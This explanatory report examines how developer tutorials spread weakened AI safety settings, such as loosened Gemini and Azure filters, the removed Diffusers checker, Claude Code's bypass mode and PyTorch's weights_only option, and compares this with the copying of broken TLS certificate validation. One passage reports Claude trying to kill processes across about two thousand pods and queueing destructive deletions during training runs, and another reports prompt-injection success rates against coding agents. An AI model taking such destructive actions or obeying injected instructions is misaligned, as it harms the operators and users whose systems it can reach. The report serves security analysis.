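# Developer tutorials and the spread of weakened AI safety settings

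## What is a weakened AI safety setting, and why compare it with broken TLS?

Most companies that build on AI models use models run by a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Their apps send text over the internet to the provider, whose computers run the model and send back an answer. Providers add protections against harmful content to these hosted models and let developers adjust some of these protections. A weakened AI safety setting is one that a developer has made less protective than the provider's default.

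Developers weaken AI safety settings for many reasons, some of them good. Sometimes they are following other people's advice. A developer meets an error or a blocked response, searches for the message, finds a forum answer or tutorial with a few lines of code that make the problem go away, and pastes them in. Security researchers have studied this kind of copying since the early 2010s in TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, because they kept finding phone apps with one of its central checks switched off. Hardly anyone has studied it for AI settings. The TLS research is the closest comparison available, but how well it applies to AI settings is an open question.

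### How an app calls a model, and where protection sits

An app reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. Each request, or API call, specifies a model, contains the input text, and can include settings. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a call to a Gemini model can include a list that pairs categories of harm, such as hate speech, with thresholds for blocking. The safety setting takes up six of the thirteen lines in Google's Python example.

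AI safety protections can be applied in four places, the deepest of which is the model's training. Providers train their models to decline certain requests, and these refusals appear as ordinary text in place of an answer. A developer can steer the model with written instructions, but adjusting a filter threshold does not change its training.

The provider runs its own checks around the model, and some of these stay on regardless of the developer's settings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by built-in protections that developers cannot modify or disable.

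Adjustable filters are the part that most concerns developers. They are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, running on the provider's servers. They score the user's prompt and the model's response for several kinds of harm and block whatever reaches the threshold the developer has chosen. A filter can block a prompt before the model responds or remove the response afterwards. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior, and the model gets no feedback after a block. Loosening a filter therefore changes only how much content gets through, not the model itself.

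The remaining place is the software around an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. This software can show a prompt before an action and wait for a person to approve it. Depending on the product, a developer may be able to switch these permission prompts off or approve whole classes of action in advance.

Developers can change adjustable filters and, in many products, permission prompts, while the provider controls training and built-in protections. Developers can easily miss the difference, since they see only that the answer did not come. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained to Microsoft that prompts about booking medical appointments still drew an apology and a refusal, although the filters for violence and self-harm were already at their lowest blocking level. The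 wording suggests a trained refusal, because a filter block on that service normally produces an error or a flag on the response. If that reading of a single forum post is right, loosening the filters further would have removed some protection without stopping the refusals.

Many developers never change these settings, so the starting value matters. A safe default is a protective value that applies when the developer does nothing. By default, filters on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service check prompts and responses for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and block anything of medium severity or worse. The adjustable filters on Google's recent Gemini models are off until a developer turns them on. Google relies instead on built-in protections and what it calls "the model's inherent safety".

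A downgrade is a change that makes a setting less protective than its default. For example, raising an Azure filter's threshold so that it blocks only high-severity content is a downgrade, but writing "off" into a call to a recent Gemini model is not, because the filter is already off by default. A recipe is a short piece of code or settings, published with instructions, that makes an error or a block go away. Many recipes are sound because they fix the cause. The troublesome ones downgrade a setting instead. The two kinds look much the same because in both cases the developer pastes something in and the error stops.

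### What certificate validation is for

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which many developers and most of the older papers call SSL after its predecessor, is meant to let two computers communicate privately across a network that neither controls. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, Rescorla writes that the server should prove its identity and that outsiders should be unable to read the data or alter it without detection, even when an attacker has complete control of the network.

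Encryption alone cannot deliver that. An app that encrypts a password flawlessly and sends it to the wrong computer has protected nothing. When a connection opens, the server therefore presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key, and the app has to decide whether to believe it. That decision is certificate validation. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, concentrate on two of its steps:

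- **Chain of trust.** The app follows the signatures from the server's certificate upward until it arrives at a certificate authority on its own list of trusted ones. It also checks that the certificates have not expired.
- **Hostname.** The app compares the name in the certificate with the name of the server it meant to reach.

Both steps are necessary. Anyone can obtain a genuine certificate for a domain they own, and only the hostname check reveals that it isn't for the domain the program meant to reach. Georgiev and colleagues tested a range of programs, including payment software, with such a certificate and found some that accepted it and revealed secret data.

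People can tamper with the check because the TLS standard leaves it to other software. Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the people who design and build whatever runs on top of TLS. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, requires the client to verify that the server's identity matches the one it expected, but someone has to write the code that does this, and others can replace it.

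Suppose an app accepts any certificate, and its user joins a café Wi-Fi network run by an attacker. When the app looks up its server's address, the attacker replies with the address of her own machine, which presents a certificate she made herself. A correct app would detect an unknown signer or a wrong name and end the connection. This app instead sets up an encrypted connection to the attacker, who can open another connection to the real server and pass the traffic along, reading or changing it on the way. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack. Google's *Unsafe X509TrustManager*, which warns Android developers about such code, lists personal information and service credentials among the things at risk. An older page in Google's Android guide, *Security with HTTPS and SSL*, warns developers that if they install such code, "you might as well not be encrypting your communication".

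Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, tried the attack on 1,009 popular free iPhone apps. They saw TLS traffic from 697 of them, and 98 of those, or 14 percent, leaked sensitive information such as logins, emails or banking data. The fault is hard for a developer to notice. After the researchers explained the problem to one developer, he inspected his app's traffic with a network analyzer, found it properly encrypted, and wrote back that he could not see what was wrong. He could not tell from this test who held the key at the other end.

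### The chain of spread

How does a check like this come to be missing from an app whose developer meant no harm? The proposed answer is a chain of six links:

1. The developer meets an error or a block.
2. The developer searches for the message.
3. The search turns up a recipe that removes the symptom through a downgrade.
4. The developer pastes it.
5. The app goes out to users with the downgrade inside.
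6. Nobody reviews the setting afterwards.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar life cycle for insecure snippets and adds the attacker who exploits the result. An invented developer, Ines, can show how ordinary each step feels. She is writing an Android app that patients use to book appointments at a clinic.

Her test server has a self-signed certificate, which is signed by the server's owner instead of a certificate authority. She uses one because it is free. The phone rejects the certificate, and the app stops with an error. Ines searches for the error online and finds an answer whose code replaces the phone's certificate check with one that approves everything. The error disappears, and she returns to the booking screen, which is what the clinic is paying her for. Months later, the clinic sets up its real server with a proper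 certificate. The app works there too, since code that accepts every certificate also accepts a good one. She gets no reminder that the snippet is still there, and it is released in the store as part of the app.

Fahl and colleagues heard much the same when they interviewed 14 developers of vulnerable Android and iPhone apps, out of 78 they had contacted. Five had turned validation off to work with self-signed certificates on test servers, using their own code or code from a forum, and had then forgotten to remove it. Another developer, whose team usually built server software, recalled that "we just implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet". The researchers also read threads about trusting all certificates on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most answers explained how to turn the check off without mentioning the danger. Those threads had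 more than 30,000 views, compared with fewer than 600 for threads on certificate pinning, which makes validation stricter.

The sixth link looks the hardest to change. Fahl and colleagues sent all 78 developers a personal warning about the fault, then downloaded the apps again three months later. They found that 21 had been fixed, 51 had not, and six had disappeared from the stores. The paper's figure of 73.1 percent unfixed includes the six missing apps; without them, it is 71 percent. Unlike these developers, Ines has received no warning.

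The interviews establish that pasting code from a recipe can lead to a broken app, but fourteen volunteers cannot show what share of broken apps this explains. Some of them had disabled or weakened validation for other reasons. One iPhone developer hadn't pasted any code but had relied on a popular networking library that came with validation already off. Others had customers who insisted on self-signed certificates.

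In the AI version of this story, a year later, Ines adds a feature that summarizes patients' messages for the nurses, using a hosted model on Azure. When one patient writes about having harmed himself in the past, the app gets no summary, only an HTTP 400 error (the code for a request the server will not process) with the label "content_filter". Microsoft's severity scale rates personal experiences of self-harm as medium, the level at which the default filter starts to block. For a clinic this is over-blocking, the refusal or removal of harmless content, and it affects the messages a nurse most needs to see. Ines searches for the label and finds a tutorial that recommends a custom filter blocking only high-severity content in both prompts and responses. She follows it, the summaries come back, and the feature ships without anyone at the clinic opening the filter page again.

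Her complaint was fair, but the recipe loosened the filter more than was needed to fix the problem. Microsoft's medium level also includes text that gives advice on how to self-harm. The loosened filter allows such text in both prompts and responses, although only a prompt had caused the trouble. Whether patients or nurses see it now depends on the model's training and any checks the clinic has added.

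Parts of this story have real counterparts. In December 2025 a developer asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site what to do about filters that were disrupting customer-service bots when people gave their personal details. Varshney (2025), a moderator there, answered that the default filters can sometimes block legitimate inputs and suggested custom filters. The developer accepted the answer, but the exchange doesn't show whether they applied the fix, released the bots with it or ever looked at it again. The tutorial *Gemini API* shows even readers who have not hit a block yet how to write a prompt that the filters stop, find out why, and adjust the filters to let it pass.

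### How far the comparison goes

With both TLS and AI safety settings, a protection interrupts legitimate work, a developer follows a stranger's instructions to stop the interruption, and the app gives no further sign that anything has changed. The TLS research may therefore be relevant to AI settings, though this is an inference from the similarity between the two cases.

The comparison has limits. A released app has no good reason to accept every certificate, but a clinic, a crime novelist or a moderation team may have a good reason to loosen a filter, so a count of loosened filters may include some that aren't mistakes. Once an app accepts any certificate, ordinarily nothing else in the connection checks who is at the other end. When a filter is loosened, the model's training and the provider's built-in protections still apply, and how much protection is lost depends on how well those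 work.

Weakened AI settings are also often harder for outsiders to inspect than broken certificate code, which probably explains much of the gap in the evidence. Broken certificate code is inside the app, so a researcher can download the app from a store and look for it. Microsoft keeps filter configurations in the customer's Azure account, where outsiders cannot see them. Some AI settings do ship with the app, as when a developer writes Gemini thresholds into mobile code, but when a company calls the model from its own servers, outsiders can inspect very little.

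It therefore helps to divide the question into steps. How many developers who hit an error look for a recipe, and how many of the recipes they find contain a downgrade? How many developers paste the downgrade, how many release code that contains it, and how many later remove it? Which of these steps have researchers measured for TLS, and which for AI?

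## Which AI safety settings can a pasted line weaken?

A pasted line weakens a safety setting only if the default it replaces is stricter, and several AI defaults have changed since 2024. Google used to filter Gemini's prompts and responses by default, but now filters them only if developers ask. The makers of PyTorch, a software library for building and running AI models, replaced a risky default with a safe one.

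Besides content filters, a tutorial can affect the safety checkers in image-generation software, moderation services that developers have to add themselves, the permission prompts of coding agents, and the options that control whether a downloaded model may run code.

### Gemini's adjustable filters

Developers reach Gemini mainly through two services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers. Both have adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In its current guide to the Gemini API, Google adds a category for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters. The filter rates content as negligible, low, medium or high in each category, and the developer chooses where blocking starts:

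- "Block most" (BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE) stops everything rated low or higher.
- "Block some" (BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE) stops medium and high.
- "Block few" (BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH) stops only high.
- "Block none" (BLOCK_NONE) and "Off" (OFF) stop nothing.

The code names are easy to misread. BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH sounds strict, but it is the loosest value that still blocks anything.

The Gemini API's safety rating measures how likely content is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In an example from Google's guide, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence more violent. A developer who picks "Block few" therefore lets through some severe content whose rated probability of harm is not high.

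Google Cloud's filters score severity as well as probability and, by default, block text when either score reaches the threshold. In a sample response in Google's Cloud guide, the hate speech filter gives a probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28, rated low. Under the guide's rules, "Block most" would block that text by default but allow it if only probability counted. The same pasted threshold can therefore protect users differently on the two services.

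Another sample in the Cloud guide shows over-blocking. The code tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. All four filters are set to "Block most", and the response is blocked even though insults to the universe harass nobody. The harassment filter rated the probability of harassment as medium, at 0.72. "Block some" would also have blocked the list, but "Block few" would have let it through.

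BLOCK_NONE and OFF both let all of this content through. Google's guide for app developers explains that with BLOCK_NONE, the filter still rates the content and returns the ratings, so the app can apply its own rules. With OFF, the app gets no ratings. Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to developers who run their own moderation, although on Google Cloud it restricts that setting to some customers. The difference isn't obvious from the names. In January 2026 a developer asked about it on Google's forum, in a thread titled *Difference between BLOCK_NONE and OFF in Gemini API SafetySettings?*, and got no answer that month. The current Gemini API guide lists only Off.

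Neither value changes the model's training or the built-in protections. Two fixed filters also stay on. One blocks prohibited content, chiefly child sexual abuse material, in prompts and responses. The other blocks responses that might reveal sensitive personal details, such as a bank account number. Turning off the adjustable filters removes a second check on what the model writes in the remaining categories. The risk falls on the app's users and the people its output is about.

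### How Gemini's default went from "Block some" to "Off"

In July 2024 the default was "Block some" in all four categories. Google said in its guide that this baseline would work for most uses and advised developers to change it only if their application consistently required it. OFF was not yet a listed value. A recipe that set every category to BLOCK_NONE weakened the protection by letting through content rated medium or high, which the default would have blocked.

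The first change came on September 24, 2024, when Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced new versions of two Gemini 1.5 models in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. The filters would no longer apply to these versions by default, because Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick wanted developers to choose the configuration that suited them. They gave no figures on how much more harmful content would get through.

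By November 2025, Google's guide listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for all others, with separate rules for the elections category. Higher up, the same page still had a sentence from the 2024 version, according to which the filters block content rated medium or high by default. A developer who stopped reading there would have believed that a newer model filtered this content by default when it didn't.

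In 2026 the default for Gemini's adjustable safety filters became "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Few models with a different default remain. According to Google's API changelog, the company shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on June 1, 2026, and since September 18 it has offered the 2.5 models only to people who had already used them. A developer who starts a new Gemini project today therefore begins with these filters off.

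Some apps lost their filters when a developer switched models, without anyone pasting in a line of code. Suppose a developer built an app on an early Gemini 1.5 model in mid-2024 and left the safety settings at their defaults, which blocked content rated medium or high. When she later changed the model name in her code to a 2.5 model, the default changed too and the blocking stopped. She had never added safety settings to her code, so nothing there would show that the default was different.

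Setting every category to BLOCK_NONE changes almost nothing on current models, where the filters are off by default. The service may return ratings as a result, but it blocks just as much as before. The pasted lines weaken protection where they override filters that somebody deliberately turned on. Many BLOCK_NONE lines in public code weakened the filters when they were written but no longer do, so a useful count of downgrades has to record the model and the date as well as the setting.

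Some of Google's own pages are out of date. One section of its Cloud guide still labels "Block some" as the default, and in May 2026 *Understand and use safety settings*, on Google's Chinese site for app developers, also gave the old default. On Azure, by contrast, a recipe that raises the threshold still weakens the default protection.

### Safety checkers in image-generation libraries

Some developers download an open model and run it on their own computers. The output then reaches the user without passing through a provider, and any check on it is code that the developer can edit.

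Diffusers, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is a common way to run image models. The early Stable Diffusion models, released in 2022, came with a safety checker, a second, smaller model that compares each finished image with a fixed list of concepts, almost all of them sexual. If the image is too close to one of them, the library returns a black picture. The checker runs by default when the model comes with one, but even then it misses violent images because violence is not on its list.

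An image model's safety checker sometimes replaces a harmless portrait with a black picture, and developers look for a fix. The usual one is to load the model without the checker, which takes a single argument. The library warns developers not to show unfiltered results in services open to the public, but it still loads the model. These image models aren't trained to refuse requests as chat models are, so without the checker little limits what they produce, apart from whatever their makers left out of the training data. Removing the checker poses little risk when someone generates pictures alone at home, but on a public website it puts every visitor at risk, along with anyone whose likeness users put into a prompt.

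The default has also changed with newer models. The Diffusers code for Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, does not include such a checker, so a developer who wants one has to add it.

### Moderation that exists only if someone adds it

A moderation service is a classifier that developers call separately from the model. OpenAI has offered a free one since 2022. The developer sends it text and receives a score for each of several kinds of harm. The service does not block anything, so the developer must write code that acts on the scores. An ordinary call to a model does not pass through the service.

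A tutorial can leave out moderation without containing a bad line. Its ten lines of code send the user's message to a model and print the answer. A reader who copies them gets a working chatbot with no moderation beyond what the provider applies anyway. This is not strictly a downgrade, because the extra moderation was never there by default, but the effect on users is the same as if the developer had removed it.

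The omission is harder to spot with one Google setting. *SafetySpec*, a Google reference page for developers, describes a separate switch called "enable", which is false by default. The safety thresholds apply only when the developer sets it to true, so someone could copy a list of strict thresholds, forget the switch and have no filtering. The adjustable filters on recent Gemini models are also now off by default, so developers who follow a tutorial that never mentions them will leave them off.

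Omissions usually do less harm with TLS, because most libraries validate certificates unless a developer writes code to turn validation off. Omissions are also hard to count, since a moderation call that is missing from an app may still happen on the company's servers. And many apps, such as a tool that sorts a company's invoices, don't need one.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A chatbot with weak filters may show someone harmful text, but a coding agent works directly on a developer's computer, so if it acts without approval, it can delete files or send passwords to a stranger. It may do this by mistake or because of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file the agent reads.

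Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes that decide what its agent, Claude Code, may do without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code can read without asking but asks before most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. Claude Code starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in Manual mode on Enterprise plans and for developers who pay through an API key. In the settings file, Manual mode is still named "default", although it is no longer the default for many users.

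The bypassPermissions mode removes the prompts and the second model's review. The agent can then run commands immediately and change files that other modes protect, including its own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. A developer can turn the mode on with a command-line option whose name begins with "dangerously". Anthropic recommends using it only inside a container or virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the rest of the computer.

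Some checks still apply when bypass is enabled. The agent still cannot take actions that the user or company has explicitly forbidden, and it still asks before deleting something critical, such as the user's whole home folder. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility, but it doesn't appear again once they agree. A downloaded project's settings file cannot turn on bypass, but it can start a terminal session in a mode that accepts most file edits without asking. Companies can also block bypass for their staff.

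During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A developer who uses bypass mode loses this protection, because no second model checks the commands.

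Permission prompts may protect users less than expected. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate is not by itself proof of carelessness. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which researchers had replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is wide. On this evidence, moving from prompts to auto mode does not appear to reduce protection. Moving to bypass mode removes both the prompts and auto mode's more effective check.

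Bypass mode is also common, and it is one of the few AI downgrades for which a provider has published a usage figure. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in isolated environments, or how many of the users got the option from a tutorial.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents accepts a list of allowed tools, but Anthropic warns that the list only approves those tools in advance. If the list contains only "Read" and the developer also uses bypassPermissions, the agent can still edit files and run any command. A pasted snippet could easily include both settings, and a developer who sees the list might assume that the agent can only read files.

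OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate protections that are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. An approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's settings guide defines "full access" as an approval policy of "never" with a sandbox setting called "danger-full-access". A recipe that changes only the approval policy stops the prompts but leaves the sandbox in place, while one that sets both also removes the sandbox.

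When every prompt is turned off, safety depends heavily on how well the model resists manipulation. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack agents with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against recent Claude models in bypass mode, and 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The tests left out the protections that both companies build into their browser extensions, so they compare the models more than the finished products. They also covered only attacks by outsiders, not the agent's own mistakes.

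### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run programs when they are loaded. This puts at risk whoever loads the file and everything their computer can access. On a company server, that may include customer data and the keys to other systems.

PyTorch has traditionally saved models in pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as data. An attacker can publish a model file with hidden instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. The weights_only option limits loading to numbers and a short list of approved types. PyTorch turned it on by default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. This made old tutorials safer without anyone editing them, because loading commands that don't set the option now reject dangerous files.

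It also broke the loading of some legitimate older files. According to the error message, setting weights_only to false will probably work, but this can let the file run any code and is only for files from a trusted source. In this case the developer doesn't need a forum to find the workaround. By comparison, Google's sample error for a blocked Gemini request contains a request to modify the input and doesn't mention any setting.

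In 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even when weights_only was set to True, the safe value. Developers who had followed the best advice were still exposed until they upgraded to version 2.6, which fixed the flaw.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, has an option called trust_remote_code. Some models on Hugging Face's site need Python code that the library does not yet contain, so their authors supply it with the model. The option is off by default, and trying to load such a model produces an error that names the option. Turning it on lets the author's code run with the same access as the developer's own programs. That may be reasonable for a model from a known laboratory, but authors can change the code later, and an app that always fetches the newest version will run the new code even if no one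 has read it. Developers can prevent this by fixing the version the app uses. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware, though the scans can miss a new attack.

The table sets the five kinds side by side.

| Setting | Default | What the pasted line or omission removes | What stays on | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters on hosted models | Off on Gemini 2.5 and later; medium and above on Azure | On Azure, blocking of medium-severity content; on recent Gemini models, almost nothing | The model's training and the provider's built-in protections | The app's users and the people its output is about |
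| Safety checker in Diffusers | On if the model comes with one; Stable Diffusion XL has none | The check for sexual images | Only the effects of what the makers left out of the training data | Visitors to a public service and people shown in its images |
| Separate moderation services | Absent until the developer adds them | The extra check, by omission | The model's training and any checks the provider always runs | The app's users |
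| Permission prompts in coding agents | Claude Code: automated review or prompts, depending on the plan; Codex: sandbox and prompts | Review before the agent acts; in Codex's full access, the sandbox too | The model's own caution and, in Claude Code, explicit bans and a few prompts | The developer, the employer and anyone whose data the agent can reach |
| Options for loading models | Code from model files blocked in PyTorch since 2.6, and in Transformers | The barrier between a downloaded file and the computer | Malware scans on Hugging Face's site | Whoever loads the file and every system that computer can reach |

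## How much insecure code went from Stack Overflow into shipped software?

Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps and found insecure code that matched a Stack Overflow snippet in 15 percent of them. Most of the 15 percent comes from one snippet, which a developer could easily write without having seen it on the site. Interviews with the makers of broken apps had already shown that some developers copied insecure code, but how many did is much less certain.

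### How the search worked

The researchers began with an archive of every Stack Overflow post up to March 2016. It included 818,572 Android questions and 1,165,350 Android answers, and about two-thirds of them contained code. Most of that code had nothing to do with security, so they kept only snippets that used a security library, such as Java's libraries for encryption and TLS. That left 3,834 different snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

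Two reviewers labeled each of the 1,360 answer snippets secure or insecure, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labeled code insecure only if it was plainly dangerous, for instance because it accepted any certificate or used a broken cipher. Code that merely fell short of best practice counted as secure. Even by this standard, 420 of the snippets were insecure, including 277 of the 431 that dealt with TLS.

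The researchers trained a classifier on the labeled answers to assess the question snippets, which the reviewers had not labeled. It judged each snippet by its words and symbols, not by what the code did. In the best of five test rounds, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. Across questions and answers, it flagged 1,161 of 3,834 snippets as insecure, or 30 percent. The real number is probably a little higher, since the classifier missed more insecure snippets than it flagged secure ones by mistake.

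The researchers then looked for these snippets in apps using clone detection, which automatically finds copies or near-copies of a snippet in other software. Forum snippets are readable source code, often with pieces missing, while apps in the store are compiled, so the researchers translated both into the same intermediate form to compare them. About a quarter of the snippets were too garbled to translate, and any copies of those are missing from the results.

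The comparison went method by method (a method is a named block of code that does one job). For each method, the researchers mapped how data passes from one instruction to the next, and then reduced each connected piece of the map to a list of counts, such as the number of calls and the number of returns. They compared a snippet's list *x* with an app's list *y* using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

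J(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Identical lists score 1, and a match needed at least 0.91, so short snippets had to match almost exactly. If a snippet's counts add up to 20 and the app's list is the same except for one extra call, the score is 20/21, or 0.95, and the two match. If the snippet's counts add up to only 10, one extra call lowers the score to 10/11, or 0.909, and the two don't match.

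Two unrelated short pieces of code can still have the same counts by chance, so the researchers also required the app's method to contain all of the snippet's constants, such as the name of a cipher or a key written into the code, and all of its calls to security libraries.

The search covered 1,305,820 free apps downloaded from Google Play between October 2015 and May 2016. Insecure snippets appeared in 196,403 of them, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps. Most of the matches involved TLS. Insecure TLS snippets were in 183,268 apps, and secure ones were in only 441.

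The gap between those two numbers overstates the problem. Neither count includes apps that rely on Android's default validation, and the search would also miss some safe copies. For example, a developer who pastes code for certificate pinning has to replace the example's key with the real one, so the constants no longer match.

### One snippet accounts for most of the apps

Of the 196,403 apps with insecure snippets, 180,388 contained the most common one and the other 16,015 contained only less common ones. The researchers counted 43,941 apps with at least one of the less common snippets, so 27,926 apps must have contained both the most common snippet and at least one other.

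| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The most common insecure snippet | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |
| Both the most common one and another | 27,926 | 2.1% |
| Only other insecure snippets | 16,015 | 1.2% |

More than three-quarters of the affected apps contained the most common snippet and no other. The TLS results depend on that snippet even more, since only 2,880 apps, or 0.2 percent, had an insecure TLS snippet without having that one. The headline finding therefore depends on whether developers copied this snippet from Stack Overflow.

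The code is an empty trust manager. On Android, a trust manager checks a server's certificate and rejects a bad one by raising an error. Java requires every trust manager of this type to have the methods checkClientTrusted, checkServerTrusted and getAcceptedIssuers. In the snippet, these methods do nothing, so the app accepts every certificate.

The clone detector could not compare empty methods, because they have no instructions or constants. Fischer and colleagues therefore had the program check the name of each empty method it found in an app and record a match if the name was one of those three. They write that this identifies empty trust managers without false positives, which is probably true.

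But Java requires these method names, so any two developers who switch off the check this way will produce the same three methods, even if neither has ever read a forum. Many code editors will write the empty methods for a developer who starts a new trust manager. So 180,388 is a good count of apps that contained an empty trust manager, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them got it from Stack Overflow. Counts of BLOCK_NONE lines in public code have the same problem, because everyone who uses that Gemini setting has to type the same word.

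The detector had more to match in the other snippets, though some are almost as easy to write independently. The most common insecure encryption snippet, found in 18,000 apps, uses the cipher AES in a weak mode called ECB. Java defaults to ECB when a developer requests "AES" without specifying a mode, so the shortest code that works is insecure, and thousands of people could have written it on their own.

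Some snippets contained passwords or keys, such as "MyDifficultPassw". A match on one of those would be much stronger evidence of copying, since two people are unlikely to invent the same odd string. Researchers can use such accidental details as provenance markers, or signs of where a copy came from, and copied Android configuration files also contained some. Fischer and colleagues don't report a separate count of apps with such keys.

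### Why a match does not prove copying

Of the 183,268 apps with an insecure TLS snippet, 182,659 matched code from a question and 22,040 matched code from an answer, with some apps matching both. This is odd if developers were copying solutions, because people who are stuck usually look for an answer, and the code in a question is often what the asker already has and can't get to work.

The asker may have got that code from a tutorial, another forum or their own app, and in the last case the code traveled from an app to Stack Overflow, not the reverse. But a question can also be a source of working code when the asker's problem lies elsewhere. For example, someone who asks why a download is slow might include an empty trust manager that does exactly what another reader wants. The counts don't show which of these happened.

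Fischer and colleagues admit that a snippet and its match in an app could both have come from a third source. They think this unlikely, partly because Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind and developers often turned to it with security problems. They also found that apps contained more copies of snippets with more views. Among insecure snippets from questions, the quarter with the most matches averaged 2,792 views, compared with 1,373 for the quarter with the fewest.

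Copying would produce that pattern, but so would a problem that many developers share. If thousands of them have trouble with self-signed certificates, many will visit the question and many will write an empty trust manager, including some who never visited. Comparing the dates of the post and the app code would give better evidence, because code that was in an app before the post went up can't have come from it. Fischer and colleagues do not report that comparison.

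### Libraries can multiply one mistake

A likely third source is code that the app's developer never looked at. Most apps include ready-made libraries that show ads, report crashes or measure how people use the app. If a library contains an empty trust manager, every app that includes it does too, and a clone detector counts each app as another match. A single mistake in one library could therefore account for thousands of matches.

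*An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities* (2014) raised this objection before the 15 percent figure was published, criticizing earlier research for failing to separate developers' own mistakes from those in advertising and analytics libraries. It separated them by comparing the folder names inside each app with a list of known libraries. Fischer and colleagues offer no such breakdown, so an unknown share of their matches may be library code.

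For *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation*, Pourali, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of popular apps on real phones, intercepted the traffic and presented each app with four kinds of bad certificate, such as an expired one or one for the wrong domain. When an app accepted a bad certificate, they traced the fault to the code responsible. They treated that code as a library if it appeared in more than five apps.

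Of 5,061 apps from Google Play, 322 (6.4 percent) accepted at least one bad certificate. In a Chinese app store, 1,529 of 2,765 apps (55.3 percent) did, and the researchers attributed the difference mainly to a few popular but faulty libraries. Among the insecure Chinese apps, 48.9 percent contained a library that validated its own connections badly, while 23.6 percent validated connections badly in the app's own code.

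On Google Play, the store Fischer and colleagues searched, the order was reversed. The app's own code was at fault in 30.7 percent of the insecure apps, and a library that mishandled its own connections was at fault in 8.7 percent. This weakens the idea that libraries explain most of the 15 percent, but doesn't rule it out, because Pourali and colleagues could trace the fault in fewer than half of the insecure Google Play apps and tested the apps years later.

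A library can also make an app's other connections insecure. Android lets any code inside an app replace the default certificate check for the whole app. If a crash-reporting library installs a check that accepts any certificate, other parts of the app that rely on the default will do the same, even if their own code is correct. Pourali and colleagues call this validation hijacking. They found it in 21.1 percent of the insecure Google Play apps and 34.3 percent of the insecure Chinese ones.

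One library that does this is Bugly, a crash-reporting tool from the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers found it replacing the default check in 342 apps. In a coloring game with more than 100 million downloads, they used the weakness to replace an advertisement with a fake login form. When Pourali and colleagues reported the problem to Bugly, its maintainers refused to accept that it was a fault in their library, whereas the 2014 paper had assumed that library faults would be easy to fix because the provider could send out an update. Google acknowledged the weakness in Android but said it could not fix it without the risk of breaking existing apps.

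In the newest measurement, *Okara* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues tested 37,349 apps by presenting them with certificates that were either from an unknown authority or for the wrong domain. They found faults in 3.19 percent of the apps from Google Play and 39.40 percent of those from a Chinese app store. They attributed 41 percent of the vulnerabilities to libraries, but could locate the faulty code in only about half of the vulnerable apps.

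Stack Overflow could still be the source of a fault that apps get from a library. A library developer can paste from a forum as easily as anyone else, and the snippet then reaches every app that includes the library. The number of affected apps can therefore be much larger than the number of people who pasted the code. If 10,000 apps have the same fault because of one library, warning their developers about forum answers will not help, but persuading the one company that maintains the library to fix it might.

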